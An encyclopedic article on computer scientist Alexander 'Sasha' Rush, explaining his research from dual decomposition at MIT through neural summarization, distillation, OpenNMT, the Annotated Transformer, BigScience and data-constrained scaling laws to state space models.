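# Alexander "Sasha" Rush: his career and research from MIT to Cornell Tech, Hugging Face and Cursor

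## Doctoral work at MIT: splitting hard language problems into easy ones

Alexander "Sasha" Rush is an American computer scientist who works on natural language processing, the development of software that analyzes, translates and writes human language. He earned his doctorate at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in 2014, then did a postdoc at Facebook's AI laboratory, where he turned to neural networks. According to his homepage, *Sasha Rush*, he was a professor from 2016 to 2026, first at Harvard and then at Cornell Tech, Cornell's New York City campus. He also worked part-time from 2019 to 2024 at Hugging Face, a company that distributes open-source machine learning software. During those years he became interested in state space models, an alternative to the design behind most large language models. He then helped train the Composer coding models at Cursor, the company behind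 an AI code editor, until August 2026.

Rush did his graduate work at MIT under Michael Collins, a specialist in statistical parsing. Collins moved to Columbia University while Rush was his student, and Rush spent much of his doctorate there, though his degree is from MIT. He later told Potts (2022), in *Podcast episode*, that he had been "a grad student of Columbia", had also worked a bit at Google, and had written very large translation and parsing systems in C++.

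Collins supervised both of Rush's MIT theses, the master's thesis *Efficient Lagrangian Relaxation Algorithms for Exact Inference in Natural Language Tasks* (2011) and the doctoral thesis *Lagrangian relaxation for natural language decoding* (2014). Both are about how a program can find the single best answer, and prove that it is the best, when there are far too many candidates to check.

### Why two models are harder than one

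Most of the systems Rush worked on as a student did structured prediction, which means they predicted an output with interdependent parts rather than a single label. For example, a part-of-speech tagger marks each word of a sentence as a noun, a verb and so on, and a parser builds a parse tree that shows how the words group into phrases. In both cases, researchers first fit a scoring function to sentences that people have annotated by hand. The program then searches for the highest-scoring output, which is called decoding.

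The number of candidates grows exponentially with the length of the sentence. With 50 possible tags, a ten-word sentence has nearly 10^17 tag sequences. For a simple model, dynamic programming still finds the best sequence without listing them all, because it solves each small piece once and reuses the result.

Combining two models is useful when one has information the other lacks. A basic parser, for example, has no information about which tags tend to follow each other, so a tagger can supply it. In translation, one model proposes English phrases for the French ones, and the second is a language model, which assigns probabilities to text, usually by predicting the next word or word piece. It scores how well the result reads as English. Adding the two models' scores for a given candidate is easy, but finding the candidate with the highest sum is hard, because the parser's highest-scoring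 parse, for instance, may contain tags that the tagger scores badly.

The classical solution, from 1964, merges the two models into one big grammar and runs an ordinary parser on it. This method is exact, but with a realistic tag set it is too slow to be of much use. Rush and Collins (2014) calculate the slowdown in *A Tutorial on Dual Decomposition and Lagrangian Relaxation for Inference in Natural Language Processing*, first published in 2012. Parsing alone takes time proportional to G³n³, for a grammar with G phrase symbols and a sentence of n words. A trigram tagger scores each tag by looking at the two tags before it, so with T tags it has T² possible states. In the merged grammar, every phrase has to record the tagger's state at its left and right edges. A rule that joins two phrases involves three such edges, so the running time grows by a factor of (T²)³, or T⁶. That factor is 15,625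 with five tags and more than 15 billion with fifty.

### Dual decomposition

The solution came from operations research. Rush's master's thesis opens with the 1971 algorithm of Michael Held and Richard Karp for the traveling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest round trip through a set of cities. Held and Karp dropped the rule that every city must touch exactly two roads. Without that rule, the solution is almost a minimum spanning tree, the shortest set of roads that connects every city, and a greedy algorithm can find it quickly. They then lengthened the roads at cities with too many and shortened the roads at cities with too few, and solved the problem again. If the result is ever a round trip, it is the shortest one.

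Dual decomposition applies this idea to two models by splitting a hard search problem into easier ones and adjusting the models' scores until their answers agree. Let f(y) be the parser's score for a tree y, and g(z) the tagger's score for a tag sequence z. Let y(i,t) = 1 if the tree gives word i the tag t, and 0 otherwise, and define z(i,t) in the same way for the sequence. The task is to maximize f(y) + g(z) while requiring the tree and the sequence to carry the same tags, so that y(i,t) = z(i,t) for every word i and tag t.

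Without the constraint, the problem falls apart into two searches that existing programs already do well. So the constraint moves into the score. Each pair of word and tag gets a number u(i,t), a Lagrange multiplier, and the objective becomes

L(u, y, z) = f(y) + g(z) + u · (y − z).

Here the dot means "multiply the matching entries and add them up". Sorting the terms by y and z, and letting each half pick its own best output, gives the dual value:

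L(u) = max over y of [f(y) + u · y] + max over z of [g(z) − u · z].

Each half is the old search problem with slightly altered scores for individual tags, so the old parser and the old tagger still solve it. The algorithm goes as follows:

1. Set every u to zero.
2. Run the parser on f(y) + u · y and the tagger on g(z) − u · z.
3. If the two outputs carry the same tags, stop and return them.
4. Otherwise replace u by u − δ(y − z), where δ is a step size, and go back to step 2.

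A one-word sentence can show how the method works. The word is either a noun (N) or a verb (V). The parser scores N at 2 and V at 1, and the tagger scores N at 0 and V at 3. The total is 2 for N and 4 for V, so V is the right answer, but the parser alone returns N.

| | Score of N | Score of V | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parser, u = (0, 0) | 2 | 1 | N |
| Tagger, u = (0, 0) | 0 | 3 | V |
| Parser, u = (−1, +1) | 1 | 2 | V |
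| Tagger, u = (−1, +1) | 1 | 2 | V |

In the first round the dual value is 2 + 3 = 5. The parser's output is y = (1, 0) and the tagger's is z = (0, 1), so y − z = (1, −1). One update with δ = 1 gives u = (−1, +1). The parser now gets a penalty of 1 for N and a bonus of 1 for V. The multipliers enter the tagger's score with the opposite sign, so it gets a bonus of 1 for N and a penalty of 1 for V. Both now return V, and the dual value drops to 2 + 2 = 4, which is the true optimum.

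The two numbers had to match, and the proof is short. The dual value L(u) is a maximum over all pairs (y, z), including pairs that disagree. Restricting it to pairs that agree can only lower the maximum or leave it unchanged. For those pairs y − z is zero, so the multiplier term vanishes and leaves f(y) + g(z). L(u) is therefore an upper bound, for any u, on the best score among pairs that agree. Now suppose that for some u the two halves return the same tags. Then L(u) equals f(y) + g(z) for that pair, and since the pair's score reaches the upper bound, it must be optimal. The final u serves as a certificate, since anyone can recompute L(u) and check that it equals the pair's score.

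Step 4 searches for the lowest value of the bound L(u), which is convex but has kinks. Because a kink has no single slope, the update uses a substitute called a subgradient, here y − z. If the step sizes shrink toward zero slowly enough that their sum is still infinite, the bound converges to its lowest possible value. Running k rounds takes time proportional to k(G³n³ + T³n), so the tagger's work is added to the parser's rather than multiplying it, as it did in the merged grammar.

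### The experiments of 2010

This approach is useful only if the two halves agree within a few rounds. No theorem guarantees this, so Rush, Sontag and colleagues (2010) tested it in *On Dual Decomposition and Linear Programming Relaxations for Natural Language Processing*. They combined a parser designed by Collins with a trigram tagger from Stanford. Their data came from the Wall Street Journal part of the Penn Treebank, a collection of newspaper sentences with hand-made parse trees. They trained the two models separately and tested the combination on 2,416 sentences, with a limit of 50 rounds.

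The algorithm found a provably optimal answer for 98.9% of the sentences. The two models agreed in the first round, before any update, for 58.7% of sentences, and over 94% were finished within ten rounds. The gain in accuracy was modest, with the combination reaching an F1 score of 88.3, compared with 87.9 for a simple pipeline that feeds the tagger's best guess to the parser. F1 balances the share of predicted phrases that are correct against the share of correct phrases that the parser finds.

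Combining two parsers helped more. Rush and colleagues paired Collins's parser with a dependency parser, which links each word directly to the word it modifies. Collins's parser alone scored 88.1. Forcing it to accept the dependency parser's first choice of links raised that to 89.7, and dual decomposition raised it to 90.7, with 2,407 of the 2,416 sentences solved exactly. Solving them exactly accounted for only a little of the gain, because the score was already 90.63 when the algorithm was cut off after five rounds. The later rounds mostly proved that answers it had already found were optimal.

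Koo, Rush and colleagues (2010) addressed a harder problem in a companion paper, *Dual Decomposition for Parsing with Non-Projective Head Automata*. In languages with freer word order, such as Czech, the links between words can cross, producing structures that linguists call non-projective. When a model scores pairs of neighboring links together, finding the best non-projective tree is NP-hard, meaning that nobody knows an algorithm that solves every case in polynomial time. The researchers split the problem in two. One half uses dynamic programming to pick the best set of modifiers for each word separately, without checking that the choices form a tree. The other half runs a spanning tree algorithm, which always produces a tree but scores each link alone. The multipliers push the halves toward a common set of links.

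The table gives results for their richest model, which scores a link together with its siblings and its grandparent. The earlier results for the first six languages are the best from a 2006 competition and later work, and those for English and Czech are from Ryan McDonald and Fernando Pereira (2006).

| Language | Correct links (%) | Earlier result (%) | Solved exactly (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Danish | 91.78 | 91.54 | 98.45 |
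| Dutch | 85.81 | 85.57 | 97.93 |
| Portuguese | 93.03 | 92.11 | 99.31 |
| Slovene | 86.21 | 85.61 | 95.27 |
| Swedish | 91.36 | 90.60 | 98.97 |
| Turkish | 77.55 | 76.36 | 99.04 |
| English | 92.46 | 91.5 | 98.63 |
| Czech | 87.32 | 85.2 | 96.43 |

Some of these margins are thin, and the feature sets differed from those of the earlier systems, so the table is not a clean comparison of search methods. A better comparison uses the same model for both methods. On English development data, a commercial solver that guarantees the exact answer took 1.79 seconds per sentence, while dual decomposition took 0.23 seconds and proved 98.76% of its answers optimal. Accuracy was practically the same, 92.70% against 92.71%. As expected, allowing crossing links raised accuracy on Czech development data, from 86.43% to 87.40%, but made no real difference for English.

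The high share of exact solutions depends on trained models and real sentences, and the algorithm does not solve NP-hard problems this well in general. When Koo and colleagues replaced the trained scores with random ones, on problems of only ten words, the share solved exactly fell to 6.8%. They guessed that the real problems are easier because the word-by-word half is already very good after training. With the simpler sibling model, that half reached 91% precision and 89% recall on English without the spanning-tree constraint, which leaves few conflicts to settle.

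### When the halves never agree

For the remaining sentences, the bound settles at its lowest value and the two outputs keep disagreeing. An example from the appendix of Rush and colleagues' paper shows why. It uses a sentence of three words and two possible tags, A and B. The tagger gives its top score, 0, to the sequences AAA and ABB. The parser gives its top score, also 0, to trees with the tags AAB and ABA. Everything else gets a negative score. No sequence gets 0 from both models, so every answer in which their tags agree scores below 0.

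Now suppose each half of the problem can return an equal mixture of its two highest-scoring outputs. In both mixtures, the first word is always A, and the second and third words are each A half of the time, so the averages match at every word. Because the multipliers compare only individual words and tags, they have no difference to correct, and the bound can never drop below 0. In general, the lowest value of the bound is the optimal value of a linear programming relaxation, a looser problem that allows such mixtures as answers. The method is exact when the best mixture is a single output, but otherwise a gap remains.

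The simplest remedy is to settle for a good answer. Rush and colleagues kept the output of the last round, and Koo and colleagues took the best-scoring tree seen in 5,000 rounds. The bound is still useful, because no other answer can beat the chosen one by more than the gap between the chosen answer's score and the bound.

The other remedy is to add constraints. In the three-word example, the halves could also be required to match on the pair of tags for the second and third words. The tagger's mixture contains the pairs AA and BB, and the parser's contains AB and BA, so the averages no longer match and the false solution is ruled out. But each constraint makes the halves harder to solve, and a parser that had to keep track of every neighboring pair of tags would start to resemble the merged grammar of 1964. Rush and Collins therefore describe adding constraints a few at a time until the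 gap closes.

In his master's thesis, Rush reported that, unlike the parsing relaxations, a simple relaxation for combining a translation grammar with a language model failed to reach an exact solution on many sentences, so he had to tighten it with extra constraints. In his doctoral thesis, he returned to translation with an exact version of beam search, the usual shortcut in which a decoder keeps only the most promising partial translations at each step.

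### Awards

The non-projective parsing paper won the best paper award at EMNLP 2010, one of the field's main conferences, according to the Association for Computational Linguistics' list *Best paper awards*. In 2012, the association's North American conference, NAACL HLT, gave its Best Full Paper Award to a paper by Rush and Slav Petrov.

*Vine Pruning for Efficient Multi-Pass Dependency Parsing* (Rush, 2012) trades the guarantee of an optimal answer for speed. A fast first pass over the sentence removes unlikely links, and slower, more accurate models then search what is left. Accuracy stayed comparable to that of the full search, and the parser ran up to a hundred times faster. Rush's doctoral thesis combines the two lines of work in a chapter that uses a relaxation of the parsing problem within such a sequence of passes.

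## Facebook AI Research and Harvard: neural networks that write text

After his doctorate, Rush became a postdoc at Facebook AI Research. In a CV from his Harvard years, he names Yann LeCun, the neural network pioneer who ran the lab, as his adviser. Rush had also worked at Facebook as an engineer between college and graduate school, partly on a system that let users translate the site's text.

The research was new to him, though. Rush told Potts that he sat next to Soumith Chintala, the lead developer of the neural network library Torch, and struggled for a year to "rewire" his brain. His colleagues built everything from tensors, which are arrays of numbers with any number of dimensions, and used the library to compute how to adjust each parameter.

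Sources give different years for when Rush started at Harvard. According to Zhang's article in the student newspaper, *SEAS Adds Eight Professors*, the university hired him in 2014 and he arrived on campus in the fall of 2015. His CV also gives 2015 and lists an artificial intelligence course he taught that fall, so the 2016 on his current homepage is probably a year late.

### A summarizer with attention

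During the postdoc, Rush worked on a neural network that writes headlines. Most successful summarizers of the time copied parts of a text and joined them together. *A Neural Attention Model for Abstractive Sentence Summarization* (Rush, Chopra and Weston, 2015) describes one that could use any word in its vocabulary. Given a sentence about the Russian defense minister's call for a joint front "for combating global terrorism", it produced "russia calls for joint front against terrorism".

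The network writes one word at a time. Its input is the first sentence of the article and the last five words of the headline so far. For each new word, it goes through these steps:

1. It turns every input word, and each of the five headline words, into a vector, a list of numbers fitted during training.
2. It computes a score for each input word by multiplying that word's vector with a learned matrix and the vectors of the five headline words.
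3. It exponentiates the scores and divides them by their sum, which gives positive weights that add up to 1.
4. It uses the weights to average the input vectors, after blending each vector with its neighbors.
5. It combines this average with the output of a small language model, which receives only the five headline words, and converts the result into a probability for every word in the vocabulary.

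Steps 2 to 4 make up attention, which weights parts of the input by their relevance to the part being computed. The weights change with every headline word, so a different part of the sentence can have the most influence each time. Rush and his co-authors adapted the idea from a 2014 translation system by Dzmitry Bahdanau and colleagues.

Finding the best whole headline is again a decoding problem. Because each word depends on only five earlier ones, dynamic programming could solve it exactly, but with a headline vocabulary of 69,000 words that would take more than 10^24 steps per word. Although Rush had written his thesis on exact decoding, he used ordinary beam search here, which is approximate.

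The training data came from Gigaword, a collection of about 9.5 million news articles. The researchers paired each headline with the article's first sentence. They dropped pairs with no content words in common and pairs whose headlines contained bylines, question marks or colons. About 4 million pairs remained, and training took around four days.

The main test used data from DUC-2004, a 2004 summarization competition, with four human summaries for each of 500 articles. ROUGE-1 measures how many of the words in the human summaries also occur in the system's output, and ROUGE-2 does the same for pairs of neighboring words. A second test used 2,000 Gigaword headlines held out from training.

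| System | DUC ROUGE-1 | DUC ROUGE-2 | Gigaword ROUGE-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 75 characters of the article | 22.43 | 6.49 | 23.14 |
| Topiary, the 2004 winner | 25.12 | 6.46 | – |
| Moses, a translation program trained on the same headlines | 26.50 | 8.13 | 28.77 |
| Attention model | 26.55 | 7.06 | 30.88 |
| Attention model with copying bonus | 28.18 | 8.49 | 31.00 |
| Human summaries | 29.21 | 8.38 | – |

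The copying bonus raises the score of words and phrases that already occur in the input, because the plain network had trouble with rare names. With the bonus, the system scored best on every measure, and on ROUGE-2 it scored slightly higher than the human summaries. Rush and colleagues still considered it far from human performance. The version without the bonus described Chevron as a "russian oil giant". In summarizing news that the White House had warned Iran of sanctions, both versions named the wrong source of the warning. The version without the bonus attributed it to Iran, and the version with the bonus attributed it to the UN nuclear watchdog.

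The system with the bonus also rephrased much less than people do. On Gigaword, 91.5% of its words came from the input, compared with 45.6% for the real headlines. On development data, a version that could use only input words scored 27.89 on ROUGE-1, just below the full system's 28.48. A version that gave every input word the same weight scored 22.15, so attention raised the score far more than the freedom to choose new words did.

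In 2016, Rush, Chopra and Michael Auli published a successor based on a recurrent network, which processes text word by word and carries a vector forward as its memory. Transformers have since replaced both designs.

### Sequence-level distillation

The best translation systems of 2016 were large recurrent networks, too big to run on a phone. In *Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation* (2016), Yoon Kim, one of Rush's doctoral students at Harvard, and Rush shrank them by training a small network, the student, on the output of a large one, the teacher.

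Earlier work on distillation had dealt mostly with classifiers, which choose a single label. The obvious way to apply it to translation is to go through each human translation word by word and train the student to match the teacher's probabilities for the next word. But when the student translates a new sentence, it has to continue from its own words, and one mistake can spoil the rest. Kim and Rush therefore wanted the student to match the teacher on whole sentences. If q(t | s) is the teacher's probability for translation t of sentence s, and p(t | s) is the student's, the quantity to minimize is

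−Σ q(t | s) log p(t | s), summed over all possible translations t.

The sum has too many terms to compute. Kim and Rush kept only the term for ŷ, the translation that the teacher finds by beam search, and minimized −log p(ŷ | s). This is the ordinary training objective with the teacher's translation in place of the human one. In practice, this means training a teacher, translating the training set with it, and training the student on the result.

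They tested it on English-to-German translation with 4 million training sentences. BLEU scores a translation from 0 to 100 by its overlap with a human one. Greedy decoding takes the most likely word at each step, and the beam search here keeps five candidates. Speeds are in source words per second on one graphics processor (GPU).

| Model | Parameters | BLEU, greedy | BLEU, beam | Speed, greedy | Speed, beam |
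|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 221 million | 17.7 | 19.5 | 425.5 | 101.9 |
| Student, ordinary training | 84 million | 14.7 | 17.6 | 1,051.3 | 181.9 |
| Student, distilled | 84 million | 18.9 | 19.0 | 1,051.3 | 181.9 |

The distilled student with greedy decoding was ten times as fast as the teacher with beam search and scored 0.6 BLEU lower. Greedy decoding alone makes the teacher about four times faster, and the smaller network contributed another factor of 2.5. With distillation, the student lost only 0.1 BLEU by switching from beam search to greedy decoding, instead of 2.9.

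Kim and Rush argued that a small network does better when it uses its parameters to model only the translations the teacher rates as likely, rather than every possible one. Consistent with this, the distilled student assigned an average of 16.9% of its probability to the translation found by greedy decoding, compared with 0.9% for the ordinary student. The distilled student was much worse at predicting the human translations word by word, even though its own translations were better.

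The method combined well with pruning, the removal of a network's smallest weights. Kim and Rush first tuned the student further on the teacher's candidates closest to the human translation, then removed 80% of its weights and retrained it. The result had 13 times fewer parameters than the teacher and scored 19.1 BLEU with beam search, a loss of 0.4. Even the unpruned student ran on a Samsung phone, at 8.8 words per second with greedy decoding, while the teacher would not load.

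Sequence-level distillation is still used, even though recurrent translation networks have largely disappeared. It became especially important for models that produce all the words of a translation at once instead of one after another. According to *Understanding Knowledge Distillation in Non-autoregressive Machine Translation* (2019), almost all published work on such models used it for training. *KD4MT* (2026), a survey of distillation for translation, still takes its two main categories, word-level and sequence-level, from Kim and Rush.

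### OpenNMT

Kim and Rush released their code as part of Harvard's research software for translation. Rush's group then rewrote that software with SYSTRAN, a commercial translation company, as the open-source toolkit OpenNMT. They wanted a system that researchers could easily modify and companies could run in production (Klein, Kim and colleagues, *OpenNMT*, 2017). Google, Microsoft and Baidu kept their systems closed, and most open systems were research code with little support for other users.

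OpenNMT was about 4,000 lines long, compared with more than 100,000 for Moses, the standard toolkit of the previous generation. Reusing memory during training cut its GPU memory use by 70%. Klein and colleagues compared it with Nematus, the University of Edinburgh's system, on English-to-German translation. With a vocabulary of 32,000 word pieces, OpenNMT scored 19.34 BLEU to Nematus's 18.25 and trained about 60% faster. With 50,000 whole words, the difference in BLEU was only 0.32.

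Rush counted more than 200 publications that had used OpenNMT by late 2018, and SYSTRAN had deployed it. He later told Potts that between about 2014 and 2018, 500 lines of well-written code were enough for a state-of-the-art library. He said he would not advise a graduate student to write production code now, because professional engineers do it better. Teams of such engineers build libraries like Transformers, from Hugging Face, where Rush went to work in 2019.

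### Students and collaborators

Kim also worked with Rush on structured attention networks, which brought methods from the field of Rush's thesis into neural networks. Ordinary attention weights each input word separately, while structured attention computes the weights with a model of how the choices of words depend on each other, much as a parser does.

Sam Wiseman, another Harvard doctoral student, worked with Rush on training a network together with the beam search it later uses. Their paper was a runner-up for best paper at EMNLP 2016. With Stuart Shieber, a Harvard professor, they studied how to generate documents from tables of data and how to decide which expressions in a text refer to the same thing. Shieber and Rush had published a paper on translation grammars in 2006, when Rush was a Harvard undergraduate.

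Yuntian Deng was a co-author of OpenNMT and led a project to turn pictures of formulas back into their markup code. Sebastian Gehrmann worked with Rush and Hendrik Strobelt on LSTMVis and Seq2Seq-Vis, two tools for visualizing what happens inside recurrent networks. Gehrmann, Deng and Rush returned to summarization in 2018 with a system that first selects which words it may copy from an article.

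### The Annotated Transformer

The 2017 Google paper *Attention Is All You Need* introduced the transformer, a neural network design built mainly from attention layers. The transformer beat the best earlier English-to-German translation systems by more than 2 BLEU points. Rush needed it for OpenNMT, but it had a reputation for being hard to implement, and he found Google's code difficult to read because it was so closely tied to the company's infrastructure.

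*The Annotated Transformer* (Rush, 2018), a blog post from April 2018, rebuilds the model in 400 lines of PyTorch, the successor to Torch. The title refers to *The Annotated Alice*, an edition of Lewis Carroll's book with commentary alongside the text. The post follows each passage it quotes from the Google paper with the code that implements it, and adds Rush's comments where something needs explaining. Readers can run the whole post as a program. In a workshop version that July, Rush presented it as an experiment in replication. Most papers contain enough detail to repeat the work, he wrote, but small mistakes can still ruin the results.

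The core of the paper is one formula:

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ/√d) V.

The layer receives a vector for each word. Three learned matrices turn these vectors into queries, keys and values.

- **Q** contains the queries, one row for each word whose new vector the layer is computing.
- **K** contains the keys, one row for each word that can contribute. The ᵀ swaps its rows and columns, so that QKᵀ lists the dot product of every query with every key. A high number means a good match.
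- **d** is the number of entries in each query and key. If the entries are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, a dot product has variance d, so its typical size grows with √d. Dividing by √d cancels this growth.
- **softmax** exponentiates the numbers in each row and divides them by their sum, as in step 3 of the headline model.
- **V** contains the values, the vectors that the layer averages with these weights.

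Suppose d = 4, the query is (1, 1, 1, 1), and two words have the keys (1, 1, 1, 1) and (1, −1, 1, −1). The dot products are 4 and 0. Dividing them by √4 = 2 gives 2 and 0, which softmax turns into weights of 0.88 and 0.12. The new vector is 0.88 times the first word's value plus 0.12 times the second's. Without the division, the weights would be 0.98 and 0.02. This concentration is much stronger in long vectors, and once nearly all the weight is on one word, training can hardly change the weights.

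In the headline model, the query came from the headline and the keys and values came from the article. A transformer also applies attention within a single sentence, so that every word's vector can draw on every other word. In the half that writes the translation, a mask sets the scores of later words to minus infinity, so their weights become zero and the model can't copy the answer during training. Each layer runs eight attention operations in parallel, then passes each word's vector separately through a small ordinary network. Because the attention formula ignores word order, the model adds sine and cosine waves to the word vectors to mark their positions.

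The OpenNMT version scored 26.9 BLEU on English-to-German translation, while the Google paper's best score, 28.4, came from a larger model. Rush's post had more than 60,000 views in about its first year. Its code is out of date, and the original page now links to a version for current PyTorch, but most large language models are still transformers.

Rush told Potts in 2022 that he had not foreseen this when he wrote the post. He was skeptical of the claim that transformers succeed because attention resembles human thought. Attention consists mostly of matrix multiplication, which GPUs do extremely fast, and he thought "it would be a real coincidence" if the fastest design were also the smartest.

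## Cornell Tech and Hugging Face: open models and a bet against the transformer

In 2019, Rush moved from Harvard to Cornell Tech and took a part-time research job at Hugging Face, which he kept until 2024. Both places valued his open-source work. He told Potts that people had discouraged him from doing anything not directly academic when he was applying for faculty jobs earlier. Cornell Tech's tenure process explicitly covers engagement outside the university, and the school collects letters from people who use a candidate's software.

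His teaching also produced software. In MiniTorch, a textbook he was writing, students rebuild PyTorch from scratch. While grading homework for a large machine learning class, he noticed that many mistakes came from putting a tensor's dimensions in the wrong order, so he turned one MiniTorch assignment into a set of short exercises called Tensor Puzzles. He also wrote GPU Puzzles, a set of exercises on programming graphics processors.

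### Hugging Face and BigScience

Hugging Face had 10 to 15 employees when Rush joined and several hundred by late 2022. He told Potts that he mostly helped teams decide what a paper should be about and which experiments to run, and that he linked the company's open-source and research sides. Hugging Face's Transformers library gives programmers a common way to download, run and adapt trained models. Rush co-wrote the 2020 paper about the library with many others, including its first author, Hugging Face co-founder Thomas Wolf.

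Wolf also started BigScience, a year-long project to study large language models in public, outside the big technology companies. By Rush's count, about a thousand people took part. One working group tested whether a model trained on many tasks phrased as plain-language instructions could carry out kinds of tasks it had not been trained on. For *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization* (Sanh, Webson and colleagues, 2021), 36 contributors rewrote existing datasets as instructions, using templates such as "If {premise} is true, is it also true that {hypothesis}?" A program filled in the blanks. The collection grew to 2,073 templates for 177 datasets.

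The group trained T0, an 11-billion-parameter model, on part of this collection, leaving out four kinds of task. On 9 of 11 datasets from those tasks, T0 matched or beat OpenAI's GPT-3, a model 16 times larger. The comparison is inexact because GPT-3's scores come from one prompt per dataset, while T0's are medians over several. T0++, a variant trained on more data, answered "yes" when asked whether the earth is flat. Victor Sanh, Albert Webson, Colin Raffel and Stephen Bach led the work. Rush helped develop the template language and the tool for writing templates, and co-managed the writing of the paper.

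BigScience's largest product was BLOOM, a multilingual open-weight model with 176 billion parameters. The project trained it on a French supercomputer, using time granted by the French government. The paper *BLOOM* (Le Scao, Fan and colleagues, 2022) lists Rush among 35 major contributors. He told Potts that the engineering was beyond his expertise, and that he had not really been part of the discussions about whose data to use.

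### What to do when the text runs out

Several BLOOM contributors, including Rush, then studied the risk that larger models would run out of training text. DeepMind's 2022 Chinchilla study had found that a model's size and its training text should grow in equal proportion. By that rule, a model with 530 billion parameters needs 11 trillion tokens (words or word pieces), or more than 30 terabytes of text. By one estimate at the time, high-quality English text would run out by 2024. Most other languages have far less text, and a filtered web collection may contain only about 100 million tokens of Basque or Slovenian.

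The simplest response is to train on the same text again. Each pass is called an epoch. Most large language models had trained for a single epoch, and some researchers had warned against more. In *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023), Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues measured how repetition affects performance. They trained more than 400 models, with 10 million to 9 billion parameters, for up to 1,500 epochs on parts of C4, a cleaned collection of web pages. In some experiments they fixed the amount of unique text and varied the model size and the number of epochs. In others they fixed the amount of computation and varied how much of the text was new.

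Their starting point was the Chinchilla formula for loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen:

L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E.

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and the remaining letters are constants fitted to experiments. Since a repeated token teaches a model less than a new one, Muennighoff and colleagues replaced D with an effective amount of data:

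D′ = U + U R* (1 − e^(−R/R*)).

U is the number of unique tokens and R is the number of repetitions, which is one less than the number of epochs. The constant R*, which sets how fast repetition loses its value, was about 15 in the fit. The table shows the implications.

| Epochs | Tokens processed | Effective tokens | Average value of a repeated token, compared with a new one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | U | U | – |
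| 4 | 4U | 3.7U | 91% |
| 16 | 16U | 10.5U | 63% |
| 40 | 40U | 14.9U | 36% |
| 100 | 100U | 16.0U | 15% |

According to the formula, no amount of repetition can do better than a single epoch on 16 times as much unique text.

The experiments consistently showed that repeating data for a few epochs did little harm. A model with 8.7 billion parameters trained for four epochs on 44 billion tokens had a loss only 0.5% higher than the same model trained once on 178 billion. On 19 language tasks, repeating data for up to about four epochs made no significant difference to performance.

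Muennighoff and colleagues treated oversized models in the same way, giving them an effective number of parameters. Extra parameters lost their value faster than repeated text did, so the team recommended adding epochs somewhat faster than parameters. As a test, they trained a model on 25 billion unique tokens with 27% fewer parameters than the Chinchilla rule suggests. It reached a lower loss than the Chinchilla-sized model for the same amount of computation.

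They also filled gaps in the data with Python code, which could make up as much as half of the training data before scores on the language tasks fell. Doubling a text collection with code and then training on it for four epochs should therefore work about as well as having eight times as much unique data.

The formula's predicted loss never rises with more epochs, because D′ can only grow. But the loss of some models did rise partway through training, for instance in runs of 44 epochs, and the formula badly underestimated their final loss. Muennighoff and colleagues expected that regularization, which keeps a model from fitting its training text too closely, could prevent such rises.

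### Newer results on repeated data

Later work supports that expectation. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, worked with only 200 million tokens and no limit on computation. With standard settings, too many epochs or parameters made the loss rise. When they tuned the settings and raised weight decay, a form of regularization that pulls parameters toward zero, to as much as 30 times the usual strength, the loss kept falling as models grew. Averaging the predictions of several separately trained models helped further, and they estimated that the full recipe needs about a fifth of the data that standard training does. They also used distillation, for which they cite Yoon Kim and Rush's 2016 paper, to train a single model that kept 83% of the gain from averaging eight. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) reports that the 2023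 formula fits considerably better when weight decay is strong.

The figure of four epochs has held up less well as a general rule. Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, trained models of 23 to 361 million parameters and compared each repeated run with single-epoch runs of the same model. From these they read off how much new text would have given the same loss. A second epoch was worth 87% to 102% as much as new text. The average value of repeated tokens fell to half after roughly

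2.7 × (D/N)^0.24 epochs.

That is about five epochs at 20 tokens per parameter, close to the Chinchilla ratio, and about ten at 300. The 2023 formula gives a value of 88%, not 50%, after five epochs. Part of the gap comes from the measurement method, because loss falls so slowly with more data that a small difference in loss can correspond to a large difference in the amount of text. But about a quarter of the repeated runs that Chai and Xiong could check did worse than a single epoch on the same text, which the 2023 formula rules out.

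When the supply of text is fixed, the best number of epochs also depends on model size. In Chai and Xiong's experiments, the best number fell from about 15 for a model with 127 million parameters to 4 for one with 2 billion. The order of the repeats matters too, since finishing all the repeats of one portion of the text before starting the next raised loss by up to 0.46 bits per byte, a large increase.

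Developers differ in how many times they repeat training data. According to *Train Smarter, Not Longer* (2026), Microsoft's Phi-4 improved with up to 12 passes over synthetic text, while training for the open model OLMo 3 limits repetition to between four and seven passes.

Masked diffusion models, which learn to fill in randomly hidden words instead of predicting the next one, can benefit much more from repeated data than ordinary language models. The hidden words change with each epoch, so the training task is partly new. Prabhudesai, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings*, fitted the 2023 formula to such models and found R* to be about 500. With 100 million unique tokens, their diffusion models did best at 500 epochs and their ordinary models at 50, though the diffusion models needed more computation before they outperformed the ordinary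 ones. Rush had co-authored a 2024 Cornell paper on this type of model.

### State space models

Nearly all of these experiments used transformers, whose attention layers compare every word with every other, so doubling the length of a text quadruples the number of comparisons. By 2022, Rush had become interested in state space models, which instead carry forward a fixed-size summary of the earlier input. The best known was S4, by Albert Gu and colleagues. In *The Annotated S4* (2022), Rush explained it the same way he had explained the transformer.

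At each position k, a state space model takes an input u(k), updates its summary x(k) and produces an output y(k):

x(k) = A x(k−1) + B u(k), and y(k) = C x(k).

The full version also adds a multiple of the input to the output. In practice x is a vector (64 numbers long in Rush's experiments) and A is a matrix, but the calculation is easier to follow with single numbers. If A = 0.5, B = C = 1, and the inputs are 4, 0 and 2, the summary is first 4, then 0.5 × 4 + 0 = 2, then 0.5 × 2 + 2 = 3.

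A computer can also calculate the last output in one step, as 1 × 2 + 0.5 × 0 + 0.25 × 4 = 3. The weights 1, 0.5 and 0.25 (in general CB, CAB, CA²B and so on) depend only on how far back an input lies, so the computer can work them out beforehand and calculate all the outputs in parallel. This makes training much faster than for an ordinary recurrent network. Gu and colleagues found a form of the matrix A that preserves information over long stretches and keeps training stable.

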